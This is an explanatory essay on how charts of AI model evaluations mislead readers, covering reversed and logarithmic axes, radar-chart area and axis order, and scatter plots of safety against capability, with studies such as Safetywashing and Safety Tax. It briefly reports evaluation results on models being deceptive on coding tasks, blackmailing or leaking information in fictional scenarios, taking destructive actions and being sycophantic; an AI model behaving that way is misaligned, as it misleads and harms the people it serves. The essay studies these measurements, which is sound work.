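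Reversed axes may be rare, but they mislead people very effectively. In the experiment by Rho and colleagues, only 17% of answers about reversed line graphs were correct. The multiple-choice questions had three to six options, so random guessing would have got 17% to 33% right. One of the wrong options matched the misleading appearance of the graph, and many students presumably chose it.

Evaluators often want "up" to mean "better" on every metric in a safety figure. One way is to draw harmful-response rates on an axis with 100% at the bottom and 0% at the top, but a reader who expects larger numbers to be higher would then see a safety improvement as an increase in harm. Plotting safe-response rates instead avoids this problem, although it makes a halving of rare harms look tiny.

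Rho and colleagues tested maps with reversed color scales but not bar charts with reversed axes. Reversing the color scale lowered accuracy only from 98% to 85%. Readers may depend less on color conventions than on the convention that values increase upward, or the map questions may have been easier.

### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so harmful-response rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are evenly spaced. This is useful for tracking rare failures, but a reader who assumes the axis is linear will underestimate the gap between 1% and 10%. Lo and colleagues give this as an example of a chart that breaks an unstated convention, since people expect a linear scale unless told otherwise.

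Mixing logarithmic and linear axes can change which side of a tradeoff looks larger. Suppose harmful responses fall from 2% to 1% and accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. If one panel plots harmful responses on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, and a panel of the same height plots accuracy on a linear axis from 0% to 100%, the safety gain covers 10% of the panel's height and the capability loss covers 5%. With linear axes from 0% to 100% in both panels, the gain would cover only 1% and the loss would still cover 5%.

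Bars are particularly unsuitable for logarithmic axes, which have no zero, so a bar's length depends on where the axis starts. If the axis starts at 0.01%, a bar for 10% is 1.5 times as long as a bar for 1%. If it starts at 0.1%, the bar is twice as long. The real ratio is ten to one. Dots avoid this arbitrary length, but readers can still misread logarithmic axes. Rho and colleagues used scatter plots in their logarithmic test, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%.

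### The GPT-5 launch charts

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream in August 2025, it showed charts whose bars did not match their labels. The data visualization site FlowingData pointed out that in one chart, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. A truncated axis could not have caused this, because truncation exaggerates differences but keeps the bars in order.

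Another chart compared how often models were deceptive on coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% but was shorter than the bar for OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was labeled 47.4%. The 50.0% label was wrong, since OpenAI's published page gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%.

With the correct figure, GPT-5's bar should have been about a third as tall as o3's. The bars as drawn still showed the models in the right order, but anyone who read the labels would have concluded that GPT-5 was the more deceptive model. Viewers could tell that there was a mistake by comparing the bars with the labels, but not where it was. Making the bar taller to match 50.0% would have removed the mismatch but left the wrong figure in the chart.

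The wrong label on the chart made GPT-5's deception rate look three times as high as it was. OpenAI apologized and corrected the chart, and the mistakes are not evidence that it intended to mislead.

### The direction of "better" in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains dozens of safety and alignment results. Readers have to work out the scale and the direction of "better" for each figure.

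| Evaluation | Scale | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior on coding tasks | 0 to 10 | Higher |
| Automated behavioral audit | Maximum of 10 | Higher or lower, depending on the metric |
| Adherence to Anthropic's constitution for Claude | −3 to +3 | Higher |
| Destructive or ineffective actions | Percentage, with the axis ending at 40% | Lower |
| Questions with false premises | Dishonesty rate | Lower |
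| Lying under pressure | Honesty rate | Higher |
| Favoritism toward Claude when grading | Maximum of 10 | Closer to zero |

The same page charts the dishonesty rate, where shorter bars are better, and the honesty rate, where taller bars are better.

In the behavioral audit, one AI model tests another in simulated situations, and a judge model scores the results on several dozen metrics. Anthropic puts an arrow next to a metric when a higher or lower score is "clearly better". This seems preferable to reversing an axis, because it doesn't change the numbers or the usual upward direction. Anthropic can also omit the arrow when the better direction is debatable. However, none of the experiments above tested whether readers notice such arrows.

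The caption also warns that many of the vertical axes stop below the maximum score of 10. If an axis starts at zero, cutting off the top keeps bar lengths proportional to the scores, so a bar for 0.4 is still twice as long as a bar for 0.2. But the difference between them covers 2% of the axis height when the axis ends at 10 and 20% when it ends at 1. A reader who compares bars from two panels with different limits may therefore mistake a small problem for a large one.

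Cutting off the top of the axis is reasonable when most scores are low, since a full axis would make the bars too short to compare. The same reasoning applies to the test of destructive actions, which puts a model under time pressure to finish a difficult task. Anthropic states that the axis for this test ends at 40%. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time. A bar for 0.3% covers less than 1% of the chart's height, so the text is a much better source for the exact value.

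The height of an audit bar also combines how often a behavior occurs with how severe it is. If harmless sessions score 0, a model that scores 10 in 1% of sessions and a model that scores 1 in 10% both average 0.1. Their bars would be identical, but most people would worry more about the first model.

On the constitution scale, −3 means a clear violation, +3 means complete alignment, and 0 means that the behavior was unremarkable or that the test did not engage the quality in question. Zero is the natural starting point for bars, because bars that started at −3 would give an unremarkable model half the maximum height. Even with a zero baseline, ratios mean little, since a score of 2 is better than a score of 1 but does not show twice as much alignment.

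Some comparisons in the card can't be understood from the chart alone, however its axes are drawn. In a test of whether models invent missing files or tool results, Claude Opus 4.6 has an elevated hallucination rate because Anthropic selected prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. Anthropic explains this in the text, but a reader who sees only the chart would probably overestimate how much Mythos Preview had improved.

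## Radar charts and the order of their axes

A radar chart, also called a spider chart or star plot, shows all of a model's scores as one shape. Each metric has an axis that runs out from a shared centre, and the score determines how far along the axis the model's point lies. Lines between neighbouring points form a polygon. Designers often overlay the polygons of several models so that readers don't have to compare many separate bars.

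The area of a polygon on a radar chart depends on the order of the axes as well as the scores, so it is not an average of the scores, even though a larger polygon makes a model look better. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long inputs, describes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as forming "large, balanced polygons" on a chart with nine axes.

### How the order changes the area

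Two neighbouring axes and the line between their points form a triangle. If there are n axes, the angle between neighbours is 2π/n. The triangle between scores r₁ and r₂ therefore has an area of ½ r₁r₂ sin(2π/n), and the whole polygon has an area of

$$\text{Area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)\left(r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + \dots + r_nr_1\right)$$

Every term in the area formula multiplies two scores, so doubling all of a model's scores quadruples the area of its polygon. A model that scores 10% higher than another on every metric has a polygon with 21% more area.

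The order matters because the formula multiplies each score only by its two neighbours. In the earlier example, model X scores 0.9 on the capability axes and 0.3 on the safety axes, and model Y scores 0.6 on everything. If the three capability axes are next to each other, X's products are 0.81, 0.81, 0.27, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.27, which sum to 2.34. Multiplying by ½ sin(60°), or 0.433, gives an area of 1.01. If capability and safety axes alternate, all six products are 0.27 and the area is 0.70. Y's area is 0.94 in any order.

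| Arrangement of the six axes | Number of distinct orders | Area of X | Area of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability together, safety together | 18 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Partly mixed | 36 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Alternating | 6 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The axes can be arranged in 60 distinct orders, not counting rotations and mirror images. X looks larger in only 18 of them, but those are the orders that group the axes by kind, as most designers probably would.

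Like a composite index, the polygon's area implies an exchange rate between metrics. Raising one score increases the area in proportion to the sum of the two neighbouring scores. When the axes are grouped, X's middle capability axis lies between two scores of 0.9 and its middle safety axis between two scores of 0.3, so a point on the capability axis adds three times as much area as a point on the safety axis. When the axes alternate, these neighbouring scores are swapped, and the safety point adds three times as much area as the capability point.

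The sum of products can also be written as

$$\left(r_1^2 + \dots + r_n^2\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(r_1-r_2)^2 + (r_2-r_3)^2 + \dots + (r_n-r_1)^2\right]$$

The first part is the same for every order of the axes. The second part subtracts an amount for each difference between neighbouring scores, so an uneven model like X gains area when its high scores are next to each other. Y's scores are all equal, so reordering the axes doesn't change its area.

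With three axes, each axis is next to both of the others, so the order has no effect. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models respond to students, has a three-axis radar chart of risk sensitivity, emotional empathy and student alignment. Even with three axes, charts with the same average score can have different areas. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 cover 8% less area than three scores of 0.6, although both sets average 0.6. The number of distinct orders rises quickly with more axes, from 3 with four axes to 20,160 with nine.

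The order of the axes can change which model's polygon is larger only if each model scores better than the other on at least one metric. If one model Pareto-dominates another, its polygon contains the other's in every order, as long as both use the same axes. Radar charts are therefore least reliable for alignment tradeoffs, where each model is better on some metric.

### A separate range for each axis

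A designer can also give each axis its own range. *PLUTO* (2025), which describes a tool for assessing public value, warns that a radar chart with separately scaled axes may confuse users and distort proportional comparisons.

Suppose a new model scores 82% on every metric and its rival scores 80%. On axes from 0% to 100%, the new model's polygon has 5% more area. If every axis runs from 78% to 82%, the new model's polygon reaches the end of each axis, the rival's reaches halfway, and the new model's has four times the area. Shortening the axes of a radar chart squares the exaggeration that the same change would cause in a bar chart. A developer whose model leads on every metric can make it fill the whole chart, however small its leads are, by ending each axis at that model's score.

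The ranges of the axes can matter more than their order. If the capability axes run from 0.5 to 0.9 and the safety axes from 0 to 1, X's polygon has at least twice the area of Y's in all 60 orders. If every axis runs from zero to the better of the two models' scores, Y's polygon has the larger area in all 60.

Min–max normalization, which *SciCore-Mol* used for its radar chart, gives the worst model in the panel on each metric a score of zero, which is the centre of the chart. A zero removes the triangles on both sides of that axis, so a model that is best on five metrics and worst on the sixth loses a third of the maximum area. A model that is worst on two metrics and best on the other four loses half the area if the two axes are neighbours and two thirds if they are not.

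### The MoMHa charts

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) uses several radar charts to compare safety with accuracy and cost. MoMHa is a method for writing harnesses, the code around a language model that builds its prompts and processes its answers. It searches for harnesses that are accurate and safe and that use few tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The paper compares MoMHa with ten other methods.

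One chart has 17 axes, for seven sets of synthetic tasks, seven public benchmarks and three safety tests. It plots a joint score called J. Apart from a constant factor,

$$J = \frac{\text{accuracy} \times \text{safety}}{\ln(\text{tokens})}$$

Accuracy and tokens vary from axis to axis, but safety is the method's average on the three safety tests, so it is the same on every axis. MoMHa's safety score is 0.781, and MH, an earlier method that optimizes only accuracy, scores 0.569. If the two had the same accuracy and token use on every capability task, MoMHa's points on those axes would still be 37% farther from the centre, and each triangle between two capability axes would be 88% larger. A reader who saw MoMHa's lead on a coding axis might not realize that some of it came from refusing dangerous requests. Mukherjee and Tanjim acknowledge that J rewards safer methods on unrelated tasks, and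 they also report accuracy, safety and tokens separately.

According to the chart's caption, MoMHa forms the outer edge on all seven public benchmarks, but the paper's table of J scores shows it leading on only five. TextGrad, a rival method, beats it 0.220 to 0.205 on a legal benchmark and 0.473 to 0.446 on MMLU-Pro. The chart and the table might not contain the same numbers, because the caption labels the plotted quantity a "search-reward composite" and the paper elsewhere uses a different formula for its search reward.

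Another chart has only three axes, for accuracy, safety and token efficiency, so their order doesn't matter. Their ranges still do, but the caption doesn't give them. It says the other methods "collapse on at least one" axis. TextGrad scores 0.747 on safety, which would put it 96% as far out as MoMHa if the axis started at zero. DSPy is slightly more accurate than MoMHa on the synthetic capability tasks, 0.542 to 0.539, but uses more than three times as many tokens. In a separate calculation, the paper gives DSPy a token efficiency near zero. If the chart uses the same scale, two of the three triangles that make up DSPy's shape almost disappear.

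The choice of tasks has a larger effect in a chart that compares MoMHa with four modified versions of itself. The chart covers only five of the 17 sets of tasks. The researchers disclose in the caption that they chose these five because MoMHa's lead in J over the other versions was largest there. On those five sets, MoMHa's average accuracy is 72.6%, compared with 67.9% for MoMHa-scalar, a version that receives less detailed feedback during the search. Across all 17 sets, the averages are 64.1% and 63.9%.

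The caption also says that MoMHa-scalar "collapses on accuracy". But in the paper's table, it has the second-highest average accuracy of the five versions on the selected tasks. Changing an axis's range cannot change the order of its points, so no range would put MoMHa-scalar behind the other three modified versions. Either the caption is wrong or the chart plots something other than average accuracy.

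These problems don't overturn the paper's main result. Mukherjee and Tanjim ranked 14 methods and variants under eight scoring rules, including J. MoMHa came first under all eight on the synthetic track and third or better on the public benchmarks.

### Do readers judge by area or shape?

The main objection to radar charts is that readers judge models by the size or shape of a polygon, which depends on the arbitrary order of the axes. If they do, their judgments depend partly on a choice unrelated to the models.

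The order of the axes affects a radar chart's area, as the formula shows, and also its shape. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, which uses radar charts to study human behavior, describes placing two axes opposite each other to make a symmetrical rhombus. Placing them side by side would have produced a trapezoid. The article also acknowledges that area depends on the order.

Researchers sometimes use the polygon's area as a composite index. The order of the axes then affects the index even if readers ignore area. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* criticizes an article that did this, arguing that its author knew about the limitations but underestimated how serious they were.

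For ordinary radar charts, the objection needs evidence about readers. *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes* (Miller, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested how the order of axes affects people's ability to recognize similar profiles. Star glyphs are small radar charts, and these had eight coloured axes. In each of 18 trials, 15 students sorted 50 glyphs into groups and set aside any that belonged to none. In half the trials, the software placed similar metrics next to each other, which tends to make smooth shapes. In the other half, it placed dissimilar metrics together, which makes spikes.

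The researchers scored each sorting from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the true groups. Over all 270 trials, the median score was 0.69 with the spiky order and 0.67 with the smooth one. The difference came from data with irrelevant metrics, which did not help tell the groups apart. When two of the eight metrics were irrelevant, the spiky order scored 0.58 and the smooth one 0.52. With no irrelevant metrics, both orders scored 0.85.

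Most participants said they looked mainly at the direction of the spikes. Others said they looked at the position of the glyph's centre and the shape of the gray area around it. These answers support the claim that people use shape, but are weaker evidence that they use total area. The order of the axes had only a modest effect on how well participants did the task. The sample was small, and Miller and colleagues recommend repeating the study with more people.

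*Uncovering Strengths and Weaknesses of Radial Visualizations* (Diehl, Beck and Burch, 2010) compared circular layouts with rectangular ones in an online experiment with 674 people. Participants saw one or three coloured cells in a grid for one second. After a pause, the grid reappeared with one of the cells missing, and they had to click where it had been. They were right 60% of the time with rectangular grids and 55% with circular ones, and correct answers took an average of 1.42 seconds with rectangular grids and 1.66 with circular ones. The circular grid was better when there was only one cell to remember.

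People also remembered a cell's direction from the centre better than its distance. In the circular grids, they clicked in the correct sector 76% of the time and the correct ring 62% of the time. On a radar chart, direction identifies the metric and distance gives the score. If the result carries over to radar charts, readers may remember which metric a model did badly on more reliably than its score. However, Diehl and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, and their grids contained no polygons.

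*Off the Radar* (Albo, Lanir and colleagues, 2016) studied composite indicators, which are closer to AI evaluations. It compared radar charts with two other circular designs, one of which resembles a flower with a petal for each indicator. Radar charts were the least effective and the least popular, and which of the other two worked better depended on the task. Because the study compared only circular designs, it doesn't show how much worse radar charts are than bars or dots.

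None of these experiments had people judge which of two AI models was better, or tested whether reordering the axes changed their judgment. The descriptions in *ATLAS* and *MoMHa* show that some researchers read size and shape as signs of quality. Their readers probably do too, but it is unknown how often the order of the axes reverses a reader's verdict.

### The case for radar charts

Supporters of radar charts value them for showing a whole profile at once. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses them for 44 risks in proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. The report argues that each risk keeps its own axis and that overlaid polygons show at a glance whether a quality check has reduced the risks. A dot plot would also keep all 44 risks separate, so only the quick overview is particular to radar charts. That overview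 works best when a check lowers some risks and raises none, because the new polygon then lies inside the old one whatever the order of the axes.

Profiles may also be easy to recognize. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) draws a separate radar chart for each model as its "behavioral fingerprint" but uses bar charts to rank the models on each kind of behavior. This division is sensible because Miller's participants sorted glyphs fairly well when every metric was relevant, which suggests that people can recognize similar shapes, but they didn't have to decide which shape was best.

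A fixed template makes recognition more reliable. If a developer keeps the same metrics, order and ranges for every release, a new dent in the polygon must come from a change in the scores. Nightingale's *The stellar chart* recommends placing circular charts side by side with the same categories and scale limits, because overlaid polygons often become unreadable. A template stops a developer from rearranging the axes to suit each new model, but it doesn't make the original order neutral. A template that groups capability and safety axes will always show X as larger than Y.

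Radar charts also work better with few axes and few models. *ATLAS* advises using them to compare pairs or small groups of models rather than to read exact scores, although its own charts contain all 26 models. With three axes the order doesn't matter, but a developer with more than three metrics has to average some of them to get down to three.

### Ordering algorithms

Dorador (2025), in *Optimizing Feature Ordering in Radar Charts for Multi-Profile Comparison*, proposes an algorithm that orders the axes to make the polygons least spiky. The algorithm tries every order and calculates each model's average jump between neighbouring scores. It picks the order in which the spikiest model has the smallest average jump, and breaks ties by the largest single jump.

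For X and Y, the algorithm would group the axes by kind, because X's average jump is 0.2 with grouped axes and 0.6 with alternating ones, while Y's is always zero. It would therefore select one of the 18 orders in which X looks larger. *Multidimensional mechanics*, a study of biological materials, arranges axes to give the largest total area, which would also group X and Y's axes. A rule that put dissimilar metrics next to each other, like the spiky order in Miller's experiment, would alternate the axes and make Y look larger.

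Ordering the axes by algorithm makes the order reproducible and prevents a developer from choosing one that flatters a particular model. But someone still has to choose the algorithm, and a rule that smooths polygons tends to favour uneven models. Dorador argues that smoother polygons are less misleading but leaves user studies to future work. Miller's results don't support smoothing as a general rule, since the spiky order was slightly better overall.

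The best order under Dorador's rule also depends on which models are in the panel. Adding a model can rearrange the axes and change the area of every existing polygon, so the rule conflicts with keeping a fixed template. Trying every order is only practical for up to about ten axes, so the 17-axis MoMHa chart would need shortcuts.

### Origami plots

The origami plot, a design from 2023, removes the effect of order on area. It adds an extra axis between each pair of neighbouring metrics and puts a point on it at a fixed distance from the centre. Each score then forms triangles with two fixed points instead of with other scores. If the fixed distance is a, the area is

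$$\text{Area} = a\,\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)\left(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n\right)$$

The area is now proportional to the plain average of the scores. X and Y tie in every axis order, and doubling every score doubles the area. An origami plot therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as an equally weighted index.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, use origami plots to compare methods of generating artificial data that resembles private records. They plot five measures of usefulness and five of privacy risk, inverting the risk measures so that farther out is better. The original data, which is perfectly useful but offers the least privacy, has an area of 0.51. Thees and colleagues take this small area as a sign that perfect usefulness does not offset maximum risk. But a method that scored 0.51 on all ten measures would have the same area, so area alone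 doesn't distinguish a balanced method from one that fails completely on privacy.

The shape still depends on the order of the axes. X has three long spikes on one side and three short ones on the other when the axes are grouped, but it looks like a three-pointed star when they alternate. An origami plot therefore won't help readers who judge by the direction of the spikes, as most of Miller's participants did.

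### Charts without polygons

Other circular designs replace the polygon with a separate bar or dot for each metric. This removes the area between neighbouring scores, but position around the circle can still matter. The *Significance* magazine article *Off the radar*, which shares its title with Albo's study, points out that readers may focus on contrasts between opposite pairs when the number of categories is even. A safety metric might therefore look worse opposite a strong capability metric than opposite a weak one.

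A parallel coordinates plot places the axes of a radar chart vertically, side by side, and joins each model's scores with a line. The plot has no enclosed area, but the order of the axes still changes the pattern. With grouped axes, X's line is above Y's for three metrics, then crosses it once and stays below. With alternating axes, the lines cross five times and X looks erratic. Thees and colleagues warn about this effect.

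A dot plot gives each metric its own row and marks the models' scores on a common horizontal scale. X's dots are at 0.9 and 0.3 and Y's are at 0.6, whatever the order of the rows. Readers compare positions, which they judge more accurately than areas. Row order probably still affects which metrics they notice first and compare with each other. Joining the dots with lines would bring back the zigzags of the parallel coordinates plot, so the dots are better left unconnected.

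## Scatter plots and frontiers of safety against capability

A scatter plot gives each model one dot, with capability on one axis and safety on the other. It uses no weights or polygons, so it avoids most of the problems with indices and radar charts. But when the dots slope downward, a reader can take them as evidence that safer existing models tend to be less capable, or as evidence for the different claim that training a given model to be safer makes it less capable.

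### Two claims from one plot

To check the claim about existing models, a researcher needs scores for many models on the same tests and must choose the models without looking at the result. The claim about training requires a comparison of the same model with and without safety training, ideally alongside a copy that received an equal amount of other training.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose two developers each train a model to be safer.

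| Developer | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Capability 60, safety 50 | Capability 57, safety 70 |
| Large | Capability 80, safety 65 | Capability 77, safety 85 |

Both models lost three points of capability, but a plot of the two finished models slopes upward because the large developer's model is better on both metrics. A reader would wrongly conclude that safety training didn't reduce capability. They could make the reverse mistake if safety training didn't reduce capability but the developers of the strongest models did less of it, because the plot would then slope downward.

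### Do safer models tend to be less capable?

Wang and colleagues found an apparent tradeoff that disappeared when they added more models. In their July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, which also exposed the problem with R-Judge's F1 score, they ran R-Judge and three other benchmarks on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to indirect prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. Eighteen models have scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five have AgentDojo scores.

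The apparent tradeoff was between two safety scores, not between safety and capability. The scores were the share of R-Judge's safe records that a model correctly labels safe, and AgentHarm safety, which is higher when an agent completes less of the harmful tasks. A negative correlation would mean that models that avoid harmful tasks also tend to raise more false alarms. The rank correlation was −0.64 among seven models but +0.02 among 18, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical orders.

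Seven models are too few for this kind of plot. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. If two scores are unrelated, a rank correlation that strong will appear by chance about 27% of the time with seven models, but less than 4% of the time with 18.

The figure for 18 models is also unstable, moving to between −0.22 and +0.39 depending on which single developer's models are removed. Resampling the test questions barely changed the rankings on any of the three benchmarks, so the instability comes mainly from the choice of models.

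The audit's published scores also make it possible to plot AgentHarm safety against capability, measured by developers' reported scores on GPQA, the PhD-level science test. Across the 18 models the rank correlation is about +0.12. Someone who picks the models with a conclusion in mind can get almost any other answer:

| Seven of the 18 models | Rank correlation of AgentHarm safety and GPQA |
|---|---|
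| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude 3 Haiku, Nova Lite, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o | −0.82 |
| o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-72B, Mistral Nemo, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral-8x22B | +0.89 |

The two sets share no models. Each includes both weaker and stronger models from at least four developers, so neither would look suspicious in a published figure.

AgentHarm has a further problem as a safety axis, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety of the 18 models and one of the lowest GPQA scores, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. Incompetence probably doesn't fully explain the scores, since AgentHarm safety correlates at +0.72 with a separate test of refusing harmful requests, after adjusting for capability. But a downward slope on a plot of AgentHarm safety against capability could arise partly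 because weaker models attempt harmful tasks and fail.

Wang and colleagues also compared safety with a capability score based on GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One safety test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Scores on this test had a correlation with capability of −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, and both 95% intervals include zero. For resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the correlation was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41. So even the direction of the slope depends on the choice of safety test.

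The correlation between capability and safety also depends on the developer. On the blackmail and leaking test, more capable models tended to be safer at Anthropic (+0.71) and OpenAI (+0.59) and less safe at Alibaba's Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00). Each figure comes from four to eight models, and four models would fall into perfectly reversed order by chance one time in 24. The differences in safety between similarly capable models are more striking, with o3-mini scoring 0.99, Grok 4.3 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 0.19. The researchers treat all these analyses as exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

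### Safetywashing

Two years earlier, the main worry about such plots was that safety scores rose with capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. If they do, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and converted them to z-scores. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. A model's capability score is that sum:

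$$C_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i,12}$$

Here z_ij is model i's z-score on benchmark j, and the weights w are the same for every model. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. Finally, Ren and colleagues oriented the safety benchmarks so that higher meant safer, and calculated each one's rank correlation with this number. They report the correlations as percentages.

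| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Researchers used MT-Bench to measure alignment with human preferences. It tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did, since the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 67.5%. But more capable models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A developer could have used the same 26 models to draw one plot in which safety rises steeply with capability and another in which it falls.

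Two metrics for the same property can also differ in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%.

The models in *Safetywashing*, which include Llama-2 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, are now well out of date, and the 2026 audit gives reason not to apply the paper's correlation coefficients to newer models. In the audit, the correlation between MMLU and correct labeling of R-Judge's safe records was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20. The general concern that safety scores track capability still applies, because R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which also counts correct labeling of unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU.

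### Does making a model safer cost capability?

*Safetywashing* and the audit didn't train any models, so they can't test the claim about training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took three open reasoning models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and trained each on 1,000 safety examples. In the DirectRefusal version, every example had a harmful question, a short fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. In the SafeChain version, the examples had long chains of reasoning. The table gives the results for the model s1.1-32B.

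| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training reduced reasoning accuracy here, but how much depended on the training data. For each point the harmful-response rate fell, accuracy dropped by 0.52 points with DirectRefusal and 0.24 points with SafeChain.

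The experiment varied only the safety data and the starting model, and had no comparison model trained on 1,000 harmless examples with equally short reasoning. DirectRefusal may have reduced accuracy mostly by teaching the model to think briefly, not by teaching it to refuse. The accuracy loss also varied between starting models. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost one point on GPQA while its harmful-response rate fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points, and its harmful-response rate rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

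Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. Two datasets and one training recipe are not enough to show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) also varied the training goal. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. One task asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without specifying the new dose. A safe agent finds out the right dose or asks for it instead of guessing. A judge model gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

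Plaut trained four open models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of attempts to make the better one more likely. Some runs trained for safety only, some for helpfulness only, some for one and then the other, and some for the average of both. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing. The model that judged each test was different from the one that had scored the training data.

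Across all the trained models, changes in helpfulness and safety fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77, correlation −0.88). Training for both goals at once produced another point on the line instead of a clear Pareto improvement. Models kept about 84% of the gain from safety training after later helpfulness training, but almost none of the gain from helpfulness training after later safety training.

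The line describes what one training method achieved with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and it may not be a general limit. Across the attempts in the training data, safety and helpfulness had almost no correlation (R² = 0.01), so the metrics do not force a tradeoff. The training data also included attempts by GPT-5.1, which scored well on both. Plaut notes that the runs for both goals had far fewer usable training pairs, which may be why they did no better.

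Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. That model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. On questions whose scenarios had no matching documents in the training data, the rate was 6%, compared with 40%. The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

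These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to capable agents. Still, Tice and colleagues obtained a large safety gain with a small loss of capability, while DirectRefusal halved a model's reasoning accuracy. The alignment tax evidently depends on the training method, so a plot of models from one method shows only that method's tax.

### How strong a relation looks

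Readers who judge a correlation by eye tend to see too little of it. Rensink (2016), in *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots*, asked students to adjust one scatter plot until its correlation seemed halfway between those of two others. The results closely fitted this formula, where r is the true correlation, g is the perceived one and b is about 0.9:

$$g(r) = \frac{\ln(1 - b\,r)}{\ln(1 - b)}$$

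A correlation of 0.5 therefore looks like about 0.26, and one of 0.88 looks like about 0.68. Using 25 dots instead of 100, or squeezing the cloud of dots to half its width, made little difference.

In 1982, William Cleveland, Persi Diaconis and Robert McGill found that dots look more correlated when the axes extend farther beyond them. *Evaluating Perceptual Bias During Geometric Scaling of Scatterplots* (2019) describes this as an effect of wider blank margins, while *Function estimation*, a study of hand-drawn trend lines, describes it as an improvement in accuracy. The two descriptions are compatible because people who normally underestimate correlation become more accurate when they see more of it.

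A likely explanation is that people don't perceive correlation directly. In *Correlation Judgment and Visualization Features*, Yang, Harrison and colleagues compared 19,000 judgments of correlation with 49 visible features of scatter plots. The judgments closely tracked a few features, including how far the dots spread around the trend line. Widening the axis ranges shrinks the whole cloud, which puts the dots physically closer to the line.

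Long axes therefore affect bar charts and scatter plots differently. Running both axes of a scatter plot from 0% to 100% makes the differences between models look small but may make the tradeoff look more regular. Cropping the axes to fit the dots does the reverse.

Readers' beliefs also affect how strong a correlation looks to them. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) showed people plots with correlations of 0.4 or 0.6, once with axes labeled X and Y and once with real topics, such as environmental regulations and air quality. People overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 if they believed the two topics were related, and underestimated it by about the same amount if they believed the topics were unrelated. Someone who already believes in the alignment tax may likewise see a stronger tradeoff than a sceptic does. However, both Xiong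 and colleagues and Rensink tested only positive correlations, whereas a tradeoff appears as a negative one.

### Drawing the frontier

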